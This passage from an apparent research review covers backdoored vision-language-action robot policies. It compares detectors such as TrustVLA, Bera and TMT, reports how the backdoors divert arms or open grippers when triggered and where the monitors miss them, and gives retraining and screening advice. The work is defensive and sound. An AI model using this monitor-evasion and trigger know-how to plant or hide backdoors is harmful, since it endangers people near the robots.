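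TrustVLA starts by measuring how much evidence the network has at each image patch and each layer. It passes the network's internal state there through the output layer that normally scores the V tokens in the vocabulary, and adds up the exponentials of the scores to get the total evidence E. The uncertainty is then

EU = V / (E + 2V).

In ordinary scenes, uncertainty varies from patch to patch. Fu and colleagues found that both backdoors make uncertainty almost uniform in the late layers and unusually uneven in the first. TrustVLA combines these signs into one score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set using only clean runs.

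After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for image patches that receive relatively more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole. It temporarily masks small groups of them, up to 16 of the 256 patches, and recalculates the score. If masking a group brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA fills in that area to match its surroundings and gives the policy the repaired image. If no group works, it reports a failure so that the robot can stop.

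TrustVLA detected the trigger in 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs with BadVLA and all 2,000 with INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. Most of the remaining failures came from errors in locating or repairing the trigger area. When Fu and colleagues gave the system the trigger's location, the average success rate in triggered runs with BadVLA rose from 90.2 to 96.1 per cent. On a real arm running π0.5, TrustVLA raised the number of successful triggered runs from 1 to 15 of 30 on a strawberry task and from 1 to 24 of 30 on a block-stacking task. Without the trigger, the same policy succeeded in 17 of 30 runs on the strawberry task and 28 of 30 on the block-stacking task.

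To monitor the policy, the user needs access to the network's internal states, which usually means running the policy on their own hardware. Monitoring took 6 to 21 milliseconds per query in clean runs, while the policy's average query time was between 103 and 114 milliseconds. The user also needs enough clean runs to set the alarm threshold. In a separate test on recorded data, the false-alarm rate was 17.2 per cent with 5 clean samples and 2.5 per cent with 40. The trigger must be absent from these runs. If the trigger is a blue mug and one is on the counter during calibration, the monitor may learn to treat the triggered state as normal.

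*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu et al., 2026) describes a related defence called Bera. It compares each image patch's internal features b with the mean μ and covariance Σ of features from successful clean runs. Bera flags a patch as suspicious if its distance, (b − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(b − μ), is large and it receives unusual attention in the deeper layers. It then masks the suspicious patches and reconstructs them with a separate image network that the user first trains on their own pictures.

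On four real tasks, Bera reduced how often a backdoored OpenVLA carried out the attacker's unsafe action from 112 to 6 of 120 triggered trials. Success without the trigger fell only from 99 to 96 of 120. On a second policy, DexGraspVLA, Bera reduced unsafe actions to 10 of 120 triggered trials, and the robot completed the user's task in 89. If these counts come from the same trials, the other 21 failed in another way. The trigger in these trials was a checkerboard covering a tenth of the view. Bera was less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap that fitted naturally into the scene.

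Unlike Fu and colleagues' tests on INFUSE, the Bera results don't cover backdoors that have survived a user's later clean fine-tuning. The two papers also share several authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

### Do the detectors work on other attacks?

*TMT* tested TrustVLA alongside its own detector, also called TMT. The attacks were BadVLA, GoBA, in which a physical object makes the arm carry off something the user did not ask for, and DropVLA, which opens the gripper mid-task. Each cell gives the percentage of triggered runs detected, then the percentage of clean runs that raised a false alarm. "Familiar" means the detector had clean runs of the same tasks to learn from.

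| Detector and tasks | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustVLA, familiar | 100, 0.2 | 18.6, 22.2 | 10.0, 21.9 |
| TrustVLA, unfamiliar | 100, 0.6 | 18.0, 50.9 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| TMT, familiar | 100, 1.6 | 95.4, 0.6 | 100, 1.3 |
| TMT, unfamiliar | 100, 0.6 | 83.4, 8.6 | 73.6, 0.0 |

Another group reproduced TrustVLA's strong result on BadVLA but found TrustVLA almost useless against the other two attacks. On unfamiliar tasks with GoBA, it raised alarms in more clean runs than triggered ones. The group adapted a rival method for this comparison, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, a user can't conclude from a lack of alarms that a policy has no backdoor.

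*TMT* trains two small networks on clean runs. One learns what the policy's input tokens normally look like, and the other learns how those tokens normally change from one layer to the next. An unusual result from either raises an alarm. The second network monitors only one pair of adjacent layers. TMT chooses that pair after flagging a suspicious run on a familiar task and confirming it against its own statistics.

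This makes the results on unfamiliar tasks less reassuring. Without the second network, TMT detected only 0.6 per cent of GoBA runs and 15.2 per cent of DropVLA runs on these tasks. Much of its protection against these attacks on unfamiliar tasks therefore depends on the backdoor having already fired once on a familiar task. In tests of GoBA on a real robot arm, TMT detected every triggered run without a false alarm, but so did RND, a simple novelty detector that monitored only the robot's state. None of these tests involved a backdoor that had survived a user's fine-tuning.

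### Training against a known trigger

Once the user knows the trigger, training can correct the response directly. *TMT* does this without a clean reference policy, because a backdoored policy still acts properly when the trigger is absent. The method keeps a frozen copy of the policy, π, as a teacher and trains a second copy, π′, as the student. It runs the teacher's normal actions in two matching scenes, one without the trigger (o) and one with it (õ), and trains the student on the same instruction u to minimise

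‖π′(o, u) − π(o, u)‖² + ‖π′(õ, u) − π(o, u)‖².

The first term preserves the policy's ordinary behaviour, and the second trains it to act the same way when the trigger is present. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-10 in per cent, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0, 0.0 | 91.8, 92.2 |
| GoBA | 95.0, 0.4 | 94.6, 94.8 |
| DropVLA | 94.0, 0.0 | 94.4, 95.5 |

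*TMT* calls these results preliminary, but the effects are large and consistent across three quite different attacks. A backdoor that resists clean training may therefore be easy to correct once the training data includes its trigger. Targeted examples similarly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor quickly. The experiment does not show whether the student would also resist a similar trigger, such as a mug of another colour. A second, unrelated backdoor could also remain.

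Finding the trigger is the hard part, and some methods try to reconstruct it from the model itself. Li and colleagues tested two such methods, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, on their backdoored OpenVLA. The average attack success rate across the four tasks fell from 93.3 per cent to 75.0 per cent with UNICORN and to 61.7 per cent with BTI-DBF, which also fine-tunes the model after searching for the trigger.

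A run-time monitor may be a more practical way to identify the trigger. If TrustVLA repeatedly paints over a blue mug, the owner can put the mug in view, repeat the task and see whether the robot fails. If it does, the owner could retrain the policy with *TMT*'s method, or simply record ordinary demonstrations with the mug on the counter and retrain on those. Matching scenes with and without the mug are easy to create in simulation, but on a real robot someone would have to reset everything and replay the same movements. Neither Fu and colleagues nor *TMT* tested this combination of monitoring and retraining.

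### An order of work

The most useful precaution is to choose a base policy from a known publisher, download it from the official source and check the files against the published checksums before any training. The user should also keep an unchanged copy of the original weights. If someone later discovers a backdoor in that release or publishes a repaired version, the user can then check exactly which weights they started from.

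The user should record which parts of the policy each fine-tuning run trained, along with the data, learning rate and number of steps. The record takes a few minutes to make and shows which parts still have their downloaded weights.

Next, the user can run the same tasks with each of many objects in view. Two runs per object are enough for a first screening if the policy is reliable and a trigger would nearly always cause failure. A policy that normally succeeds 95 per cent of the time will fail twice in a row by chance in 0.05² = 0.25 per cent of cases. Testing 50 objects would take 100 runs, and the policy would probably not fail both runs with any harmless object. The tasks should be ones that the policy does well, because with a normal success rate of 29 per cent, as on Zhou and colleagues' real arm, it would fail both runs with about half of the harmless objects.

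The user could save time by putting ten objects in view at once, then splitting up any group that causes repeated failures. Clutter can also make a clean policy fail, so a second policy, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations from an unrelated base, would help to show whether clutter or a backdoor is the cause. The user should also vary the objects' positions, the wording of the instructions and the arm's starting pose, since researchers have built triggers from each of these. In *TMT*'s DropVLA test, the trigger combined a word with a red dot.

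A clean result means that nothing tested strongly affected this version of the policy. It doesn't give a probability that the policy is safe, because an attacker chooses the trigger deliberately and may choose something unlike a random household object. Testing the things that people leave around the robot is still worthwhile, because those are the most likely to set off a backdoor by accident. The test protects much less against an attacker who can bring an unusual object into the room.

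The user should repeat these tests after every fine-tuning run and recalibrate any run-time monitor, because further training changes the internal states that the monitor measures. A backdoor may also have no visible effect on a new task until the policy has learned the task, as happened when *BadVLA* moved policies between LIBERO suites.

Finally, the robot needs limits on speed, force and workspace that operate outside the learned policy and that the policy cannot change. They apply whether a failure comes from a backdoor, a bad demonstration or a misplaced mug. Liu and colleagues list collisions, dropped objects and unsafe contact among the physical harms that may be irreversible. The limits can reduce the danger from collisions and unsafe contact, but an arm can drop a plate without exceeding any of them.
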